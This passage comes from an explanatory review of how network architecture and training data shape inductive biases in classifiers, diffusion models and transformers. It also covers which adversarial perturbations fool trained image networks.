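Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had already studied this question in 2021 using the neural tangent kernel. They trained a LeNet for 100 epochs to predict one artificial label and compared the kernel before and after. The kernel's alignment with that label grew far more than with any other label they tracked, and the ranking of the other labels by alignment hardly changed. Training therefore greatly strengthened the network's preference for the label it learned and left its other preferences largely intact.

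This adaptation took only a few iterations and did not always help. On a difficult artificial label, a linearised ResNet-18 with the trained network's kernel fitted the training data faster than one with the initial kernel, but was less accurate on test images. When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the same kind of adaptation greatly improved the accuracy of some models.

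Weight decay could weaken the initial preferences further. Movahedi and colleagues set it to zero in almost all the experiments whose settings they list, with the main exception of the one in which they discarded images. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) shows one way weight decay removes traces of the starting weights. It proves that in a linear network with L layers, WᵀW for the first layer stays proportional to the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L, provided the layers start in balance. If they start unbalanced, the proof needs weight decay, and the relation emerges only over time. But weight decay doesn't affect a fixed operation such as pooling, so a preference that comes from pooling could survive it.

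Other limits apply to the hypothesis as a whole:

- The researchers removed the normalisation layers from ResNet-18 and ViT in the experiments on photographs. These layers rescale signals inside the network, and they make G depend on how much each patch of the training images varies. Standard versions of both architectures include them.
- To estimate G, the researchers used random inputs with a very small spread, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. They report that this range worked best for predicting test accuracy on the synthetic data. The agreement there is therefore partly a result of tuning.
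- The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, and the experiments use small images and models with at most a few million weights. Movahedi and colleagues make no claims about larger models or about tasks other than classification.

### Diffusion models

Floros and colleagues extended the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network takes a noisy image and outputs an estimate of the score, which is the same size as the image and gives the direction in which a small change would raise the noisy image's log-probability fastest. During training, researchers add noise σε to an image and penalise the network for the difference between its output and −ε/σ.

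The score anisotropy directions (SADs) of an architecture are perpendicular directions ranked by how well the architecture learns to generate data along them. To compare directions, Floros and colleagues made datasets of 16 × 16 images, one for each pattern. Every image in a dataset was the same pattern multiplied by a different random Gaussian number. They trained a separate model on each dataset and compared its samples with the true distribution using a version of the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution has to move to match the other.

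The first experiments used patterns from five standard bases, including the discrete cosine transform (DCT). A U-Net, the usual convolutional architecture for diffusion models, did worst on low-frequency patterns, contrary to the common belief that networks learn coarse patterns most easily. It did better on patterns confined to a small area, especially near the edges of the image.

To predict the ranking without training, they replaced the input-gradient covariance with the average of F(x)F(x)ᵀ, where F(x) is the output of an untrained network. They estimated this average from a million random networks, using an all-zero image as input and a range of noise levels. If the output is roughly the gradient of some log-probability, this matrix is the input-gradient covariance of that log-probability, which connects it to G in the work on classifiers.

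They conjecture that the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the easiest to model. They reason that the log-probability changes steeply when an image leaves the region where the data lie, but little when it moves within that region. An architecture should therefore spread data most easily along directions in which its untrained networks tend to have small outputs.

Both U-Nets and diffusion transformers (DiTs, which process an image as a sequence of patches) matched this prediction. For the U-Net, the large eigenvalues belonged to low frequencies and the small ones to high frequencies. The default method of resizing images inside the network, which copies the nearest value, made the response to a centred dot lopsided, and the eigenvectors had the same asymmetry.

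The DiT's eigenvectors did not form such wave patterns. Floros and colleagues prove that its matrix has at most as many distinct eigenvalues as the image has patches. A 16 × 16 image has 256 directions but only 64 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, or 16 patches of 4 × 4. Many directions must therefore share an eigenvalue, and the theory predicts no preference among those that do. Floros and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the DiT has a weaker directional bias than convolutional networks.

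### Why is the order reversed?

Classifiers do best when the signal lies along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, whereas diffusion models do best when the data lie along those with the smallest. Floros and colleagues note that the two settings are not directly comparable and leave the contrast for future work, but their theory of a linear diffusion model suggests a possible reason for it.

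In that model, a fixed stage Φ follows the trainable weights, and the eigenvalues λ of ΦΦᵀ show how strongly it amplifies each direction. The data lie along one eigenvector. The table applies the model's formulas to a case with three directions and noise level σ = 1. The second column shows how fast the slowest part of the average error shrinks, and the third shows the relative variance of the random training steps once the model reaches the best solution.

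| λ in the direction of the data | Slowest rate | Variance of training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model has to learn to remove noise in every direction, regardless of where the data lie, so the direction with the least amplification usually limits how fast it learns. Strong amplification along the data therefore hardly speeds up learning.

A larger eigenvalue λ brings more random fluctuation. In a direction without data, the model receives only noise, so it can identify the noise exactly. Along the data, it cannot separate the image from the noise, so some error always remains. The fixed stage passes this error back to the weights, amplified in proportion to λ, and the weights keep moving around the best solution. In a simulation with five directions, accuracy at first differed little except in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.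 Later in training, the fluctuations dominated, and larger eigenvalues gave larger errors.

A classifier on a one-feature task has to learn only the informative direction, so amplifying that direction speeds up learning. If fluctuations cause the reversed order in diffusion models, training a U-Net with much larger batches should shrink the differences between directions, because averaging over more examples makes each step less random.

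### Rotating the training images

Floros and colleagues tested whether alignment matters for ordinary images by rotating whole datasets in input space and training U-Nets on the result. One rotation matched the data's strongest components with the network's largest eigenvalues, and another matched them with the smallest. Like the NAD reversal of CIFAR-10, the rotations lose no information.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ (photographs of faces, here 56 × 56 pixels), rotating the images to match their strongest components with the smallest eigenvalues gave samples closer to the true distribution than using unrotated images. Without rotation, a considerable share of the MNIST samples contained no digit. With the opposite rotation, the model seemed to produce too many 1s.

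The coarse patterns that dominate most images have large eigenvalues in a U-Net. By this account, the natural orientation of images is favourable for convolutional classifiers but unfavourable for convolutional diffusion models. But the Wasserstein distance doesn't measure visual quality, and Floros and colleagues don't expect the two to agree in general. A random rotation would be a useful control here too. Floros and colleagues also warn that other influences, such as explicit regularisation, could outweigh the architecture's preferences, and they make no claims about large models.

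Other work on diffusion models identifies biases that a ranking of fixed directions doesn't capture. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) links generalisation in diffusion transformers to local attention, in which each patch draws mainly on its neighbours. Restricting attention to a small window changes how well the model generalises.

The training noise can also introduce a directional preference. Scimeca, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Matters*, added noise of different strengths at different frequencies and got better results than standard diffusion on several image datasets. With suitably chosen noise, a model could also learn from corrupted images while ignoring corruption confined to known frequency bands. A designer can therefore partly control a model's directional preferences without changing its architecture.

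### Language models

Language models also start with strong preferences, but these depend on the random seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to untrained transformers and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased model would rank each token first for about 0.002 per cent of sequences. One untrained GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion weights ranked the same token first for 10.2 per cent of them. With a different seed, a different token came first most often. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-2 model, where the most frequent token never exceeded 0.09 per cent.

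This happens because the layers push the internal representations of different inputs towards a common direction, which the starting weights determine. Traces of this bias survive extensive training, and Li and colleagues use them to tell apart models that differ only in their seed. This preference varies from seed to seed, unlike the one in the geometric invariance hypothesis, where G is averaged over many seeds and so keeps what an architecture's networks have in common.

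Training adds further directional structure. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) examines why the internal representations of language models concentrate in a few directions. Early in training, gradients were often at least ten times stronger per dimension along the surface on which the representations lie than perpendicular to it. The difference shrank later, which is consistent with the concentration forming early and then persisting. The statistical test compared each result with only 20 random alternatives, so its p-values could not fall below about 0.048, but the pattern was similar across models.

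## Does the architecture decide which perturbations fool a trained network?

An architecture's initial biases affect robustness only if they influence where the trained network's decision boundary lies. To test whether they do, researchers have trained different architectures on the same images and compared the perturbations that fool them.

### One wave for every image

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, start from the fact that a filter that applies the same weights at every position and wraps around at the edges can change a wave's size and phase but not its frequency. A stack of such layers with no nonlinear steps therefore rescales each frequency separately, and the perturbation of a given length that changes the output most is a single wave. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that this also holds with skip connections and normalisation layers.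 If a layer discards values, the most disruptive perturbation combines the few waves that the layer merges.

The earlier result that convolution without pooling favours no frequency is an average over many random networks. A single trained network can still respond far more to some waves than to others, so the two findings don't conflict.

To test whether the property also holds for real networks, which have nonlinear steps, they added the same wave to every image and counted how often the network's label changed. They tried each frequency on a batch of images and kept the most effective one. In the table, the figures in brackets are for random noise with the same limit per pixel.

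| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30/255 | 0.4% (0.1%) | 90.2% (55.8%) | 0.1% (0.0%) | 0.2% (0.1%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30/255 | 12.5% (5.4%) | 48.1% (11.4%) | 83.7% (8.3%) | 56.9% (12.6%) |
| SVHN | 30/255 | 64.9% (3.1%) | 90.8% (5.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 50.5% (4.6%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 63.3% (5.0%) | 82.3% (8.1%) | 72.2% (6.8%) | 50.7% (5.4%) |
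| CIFAR-100 | 10/255 | 83.4% (13.0%) | 93.7% (26.4%) | 95.8% (25.9%) | 72.3% (22.5%) |

(The zeros for VGG on SVHN are hard to interpret, because a network that gave every image the same label would also score zero.)

Changing one pixel at a time almost never changed a label. Comparing these changes with the waves is reasonably fair on CIFAR-10, where a typical wave with a peak of 10/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.5 and a one-pixel change has an L2 norm of at most about 1.7. The comparison means less on ImageNet, where the wave has a much larger norm than the one-pixel change.

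An MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units had no such sensitive frequencies on most of the datasets, so the images alone can't explain them. But the images also matter. Three of the four convolutional networks hardly reacted to any wave on MNIST, even when the waves were three times as large as those used on CIFAR-10. LeNet's figure ranges from 0.4 to 83.4 per cent across datasets, a wider range than across the four architectures on CIFAR-10.

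Tsuzuku and Sato chose a single wave for four ImageNet architectures together. At a size of 10/255, it changed 35 to 50 per cent of the networks' labels, while random noise changed 8 to 12 per cent. Low and middle frequencies were the most effective on ImageNet, which is consistent with the short margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured along coarse patterns.

### Small filters with shared weights

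Which part of a convolutional network makes it sensitive to particular frequencies? Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, compared four types of layer on CIFAR-10:

- fully connected layers;
- convolutions with filters as wide as the image;
- convolutions with small filters, as in ordinary networks;
- locally connected layers, which have small filters but separate weights at every position.

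Caro, Ju and colleagues built networks with one or three hidden layers, with and without ReLU, and attacked them with PGD. The perturbations for networks with small convolutional filters contained the most high-frequency energy, and depth strengthened the effect. Locally connected networks, which also use small filters but don't share weights across positions, had perturbations with less high-frequency energy, especially when the networks were deeper. The effect therefore depends on shared weights as well as small filters. Weight sharing is the "translational symmetry" in the title of the study's journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels* (2024).

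In another experiment, they added a faint pattern to every training and test image. Each class had its own pattern, confined to a ring of low, middle or high frequencies. A network that learns to detect the pattern can classify almost perfectly. The table gives test accuracy for networks with three hidden layers and no ReLU, most of which score about 41 per cent on unmodified CIFAR-10.

| Network | Low | Middle | High |
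|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Convolution, full-width filters | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolution, small filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The pattern's strength differed between rings, so only figures in the same column can be compared with each other. All these networks compute linear classifiers, so the differences probably come from which classifier training finds.

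Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the bias with the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide band of frequencies. The principle explains why the response is broad, but not why it would favour fine patterns. A filter one pixel wide, for instance, responds equally to every frequency. Jagadeesan and colleagues likewise found that narrow filters in a two-layer linear network don't favour fine patterns over coarse ones.

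The broad response of small filters may be enough to explain the results. Most of the energy in photographs is in coarse patterns, so a fully connected network learns mainly from those. A small filter that responds to coarse patterns also responds to some finer ones, so a network with small filters becomes sensitive to both. This explanation fits the table, where the small-filter network does well in all three rings.

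The measured perturbations followed the networks' sensitivity only loosely. Rank correlations between the frequency content of the perturbations and that of the networks' weights or gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.50. Ortega Caro and colleagues point out that an attack needs only a few of the sensitive directions to succeed.

They got the same result on CIFAR-100 but found no difference between architectures on MNIST. They attribute the exception to MNIST's lack of useful high-frequency information, but a network can learn to identify nearly all the digits without their coarsest patterns. More plausibly, the fine patterns in MNIST are faint and the networks don't need them.

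### Vision transformers

If small shared filters cause the high-frequency bias, vision transformers should have less of it. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, each to roughly 80 per cent accuracy, and stopped training a ResNet-18 at a similar accuracy. The perturbations that fooled the transformers had more of their energy in low frequencies than those that fooled the ResNet-18, and smaller patches led to finer perturbations.

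A transformer does contain one layer that acts as a convolution. This first layer, the patch embedding, applies the same weights to every patch, moving one whole patch at a time. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations became even coarser. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the ResNet-18, because only one layer changed.

PGD still fooled every transformer on at least 99.7 per cent of test images, and the ResNet-18 on all of them. These success rates are too high to show which network's boundary was farther from the images, but the experiment does show that changing the architecture can move the vulnerability to other frequencies without removing it.

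The emphasis on coarser patterns isn't universal among transformers. CLIP, which commonly uses one, is an exception in the tests by Nie and colleagues.

### Directions that a transformer ignores

The patch embedding also makes some transformers completely insensitive to changes in many directions. It linearly maps each patch of r × r pixels and c colour channels to d numbers. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that if cr² is larger than d, some non-zero changes to a patch must leave all d numbers unchanged. Later layers then receive the same input, so the network's output can't change.

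For colour patches 32 pixels wide, cr² is 3,072. If d is 768, a common choice, at least 2,304 directions in each patch have no effect on the embedding. A 224 × 224 image has 49 such patches, so at least 112,896 of its 150,528 input directions, or three quarters, have no effect on the network's output. With patches 16 pixels wide, cr² is also 768, so the embedding may preserve every direction.

The margin along any direction the embedding ignores is infinite at every image, whatever the training data. The architecture sets the minimum number of ignored directions, but the embedding's weights determine which ones they are, and training adjusts those weights.

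A network that is insensitive to three quarters of all directions can still be fooled, because an attack can use the rest. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) describes pictures of a cat that look identical to the eye but that models classified as a dog, a panda or a racing car. It also describes pictures of a church and a strawberry that received the same label as a photograph of a boy with a tench, a kind of fish, and had nearly the same internal representation as that photograph. The researchers reached pictures like these by moving in directions that leave the representation constant.

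Directions of this local type exist in every network with more inputs than outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and ten logits, so it has only nine independent differences between logits. At any image where the network is smooth, at least 3,063 directions leave all nine differences unchanged for very small steps. In most networks these directions vary from image to image, whereas the directions that a patch embedding discards are the same for every image.

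### Treating shifted images alike

Convolution with global pooling gives an image and its shifted copies the same label, if the image wraps around at the edges. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a linear classifier with this property can use only the average brightness of an image. Averaging the classifier's weights over all shifts removes any differences between positions, so every pixel counts equally.

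Their simplest example has two training images of d pixels, one with a white dot (+1) and one with a black dot (−1) on a grey background (0). An unrestricted linear classifier reads the dot's pixel, while a shift-invariant one has to compare average brightness. The linear margin formula gives these distances for a 32 × 32 image:

| Classifier | Distance to boundary | Margin along the dot's pixel | Margin along overall brightness |
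|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Shift-invariant | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

Shift invariance leaves the margin along the dot's pixel unchanged but brings the boundary about a thousand times closer along overall brightness. That distance is 1/√d for an image with d pixels, so it shrinks as the image grows. Singla and colleagues prove that very wide two-layer fully connected networks learn the boundary without shift invariance, while convolutional networks with global pooling learn the shift-invariant one. Trained networks of ordinary size came close to the predicted distances.

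They then varied shift invariance in otherwise identical MNIST networks, each with 1,000 filters as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected, and adding padding lets the filters cover more positions. As padding rose from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of images that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18 to 98 per cent. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks.

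In comparisons between well-known architectures, the networks whose labels changed more often when an image was shifted were also more robust, but this is weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other respects. On ImageNet, AlexNet gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 78 per cent of the time, compared with over 85 per cent for the other convolutional networks, and it was more robust than they were. Two vision transformers gave the same label 78 and 84 per cent of the time and were more robust than two ResNets, which did so 87 and 88 per cent of the time.

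Singla and colleagues also found a case where the effect reverses. They trained networks on random perpendicular vectors and on pure waves, and measured the average length of the perturbations that fooled the networks.

| Training data (50 vectors per class) | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Random perpendicular vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, both of which already belong to its class. Shifting a random vector, however, produces many new directions that the network must assign to the same class, which can reduce the distance between the classes. Shift invariance can therefore bring the boundary closer or move it farther away, depending on the data.

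### Aliasing

Pooling can add another weakness. Aliasing can turn a perturbation of very fine stripes into a change in a coarse pattern in later layers, unless averaging removes the stripes first.

*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) summarises earlier evidence that adversarially robust networks have less aliasing in their downsampling layers than other networks. *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) investigates the same link. This correlation doesn't establish that reduced aliasing makes networks robust, since adversarial training could reduce aliasing as a side effect.

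Changing the architecture is a better test. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, made fixed, untrained changes to common layers to reduce aliasing. These changes alone made classifiers more robust. Combined with adversarial training, they did better than adversarial training alone against perturbations of limited length, and about as well or slightly worse when the limit applied to each pixel.

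*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) instead replaced the downsampling step with one that removes the frequencies that cause aliasing. Combined with adversarial training based on the one-step fast gradient sign method, this substantially improved robustness and avoided catastrophic overfitting, a failure of one-step training in which the network loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

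These results seem to conflict with those of Singla and colleagues, because filters that reduce aliasing also tend to make a network more shift-invariant. If shift invariance always lowered robustness, these filters should lower it too. But they also remove a route by which fine perturbations reach later layers, and this may outweigh any harm from shift invariance. The reversal with waves is another reason not to expect shift invariance to have one fixed effect.

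### Weighing the data against the architecture

The best evidence for the data's influence is that when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues flipped the images' frequencies, the pattern of convolutional networks' margins across frequencies reversed. They also found similar margin trends across the networks they trained on each dataset, which suggests that the differences between VGG, ResNet and DenseNet matter little for the margin curve. But all those networks were convolutional, with small shared filters, so the similarity doesn't show how much their common design matters. The comparisons with fully connected networks and transformers suggest that it matters a good deal.

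Even among convolutional networks, architecture can greatly affect how well a network handles particular perturbations. When different networks were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, their accuracy on low-pass filtered images ranged from 27 per cent for DenseNet-121 to 61 per cent for VGG-19. Chance variation between training runs could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

The networks can have similar margin curves but such different scores because a margin reflects the most effective change within a block of patterns, whereas low-pass filtering makes one particular change to each image, which may not move it towards the boundary. A ranking of architectures by sensitivity can therefore depend on the perturbation. The filter affected DenseNet-121 most, but of the four networks that Tsuzuku and Sato tested on CIFAR-10, a single wave affected the DenseNet least.

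### Why is NAD reversal worse than frequency flipping?

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, reversing the NAD order of CIFAR-10 images reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks far more than frequency flipping did, although neither change loses any information. The difference may come from how the two changes affect neighbouring pixels, but nobody has tested this inference directly.

For a row of N pixels, cosine patterns satisfy

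cos(π(n + ½)(N − k)/N) = (−1)ⁿ sin(π(n + ½)k/N),

where n is the position of the pixel. A fine cosine is thus a coarse sine whose sign alternates from pixel to pixel. Frequency flipping moves the coefficient of pattern k to pattern N − 1 − k. Writing θ for π(n + ½)/N and replacing k with k + 1 gives the new pattern:

(−1)ⁿ sin((k + 1)θ) = (−1)ⁿ [sin θ cos(kθ) + cos θ sin(kθ)].

The term cos(kθ) is the original pattern. Apart from a small correction for the uniform pattern, each flipped pixel is therefore the original pixel times sin θ, plus a second term times cos θ, with the sign of the sum alternating from pixel to pixel. In the middle of the row, sin θ is 1 and cos θ is 0, so flipping does little more than alternate the signs. A quarter of the way along, both factors are about 0.71. The second term replaces cosines with sines, which spreads out each pixel's energy, but away from the edges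 about 81 per cent of that energy goes to the two immediate neighbours. In an image, this happens both vertically and horizontally.

Flipping keeps most local structure, and a convolutional network can adapt to the alternating signs. If a filter's weights also alternate in sign, its output on the flipped image is its previous output with alternating signs. A ReLU then blocks the output at positions where the sign has changed, but a second filter with the opposite weights can recover it.

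Reversing the NAD order, by contrast, can destroy local structure. For instance, the leading NADs of a ResNet-18 look like rows of separate spikes in the frequency domain.

Training on images changed only by alternating the pixel signs would test the first half of this explanation. If that half is right, accuracy should be close to accuracy on flipped images. Even if the whole explanation is right, it covers only ordinary accuracy. Flipping caused a much larger drop in the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under attack, so a network that can learn a task in an unfamiliar arrangement can't necessarily learn it robustly.

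### Where the two accounts disagree

The same four researchers wrote *Neural Anisotropy Directions* and the study of margins, and most of the papers' claims are compatible. The data can determine which patterns are worth using while the architecture makes some of them easier to use.

The conflict is over a stronger claim. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out architecture and training algorithm as alternative explanations, and that the margins are "necessarily caused by the information present in the data". Flipping the data with a fixed architecture shows that the data matter, but it can't rule out an effect of the architecture. Similarly, Ortega Caro and colleagues changed the architecture with fixed data, which can't rule out an effect of the data.

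The two accounts differ on why a convolutional network's decision boundary lies close to CIFAR-10 images along their fine patterns. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that it does so because those patterns separate the classes, while Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute it to the network's small shared filters. Neither explanation is enough alone, because fully connected networks trained on the same images are fooled by coarser perturbations, and small filters made no difference on MNIST.

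The margin method could measure the contributions of data and architecture more directly. Frequency flipping is a rotation of the input space, and an MLP with Gaussian starting weights has no preferred directions. If it is trained with ordinary gradient descent, its margin curve on flipped images should therefore be an exact mirror image of its curve on the original images, apart from chance variation. The curves for convolutional networks were not exact mirror images. Training both kinds of network several times on both versions of CIFAR-10 would show how much of that mismatch comes from the architecture.
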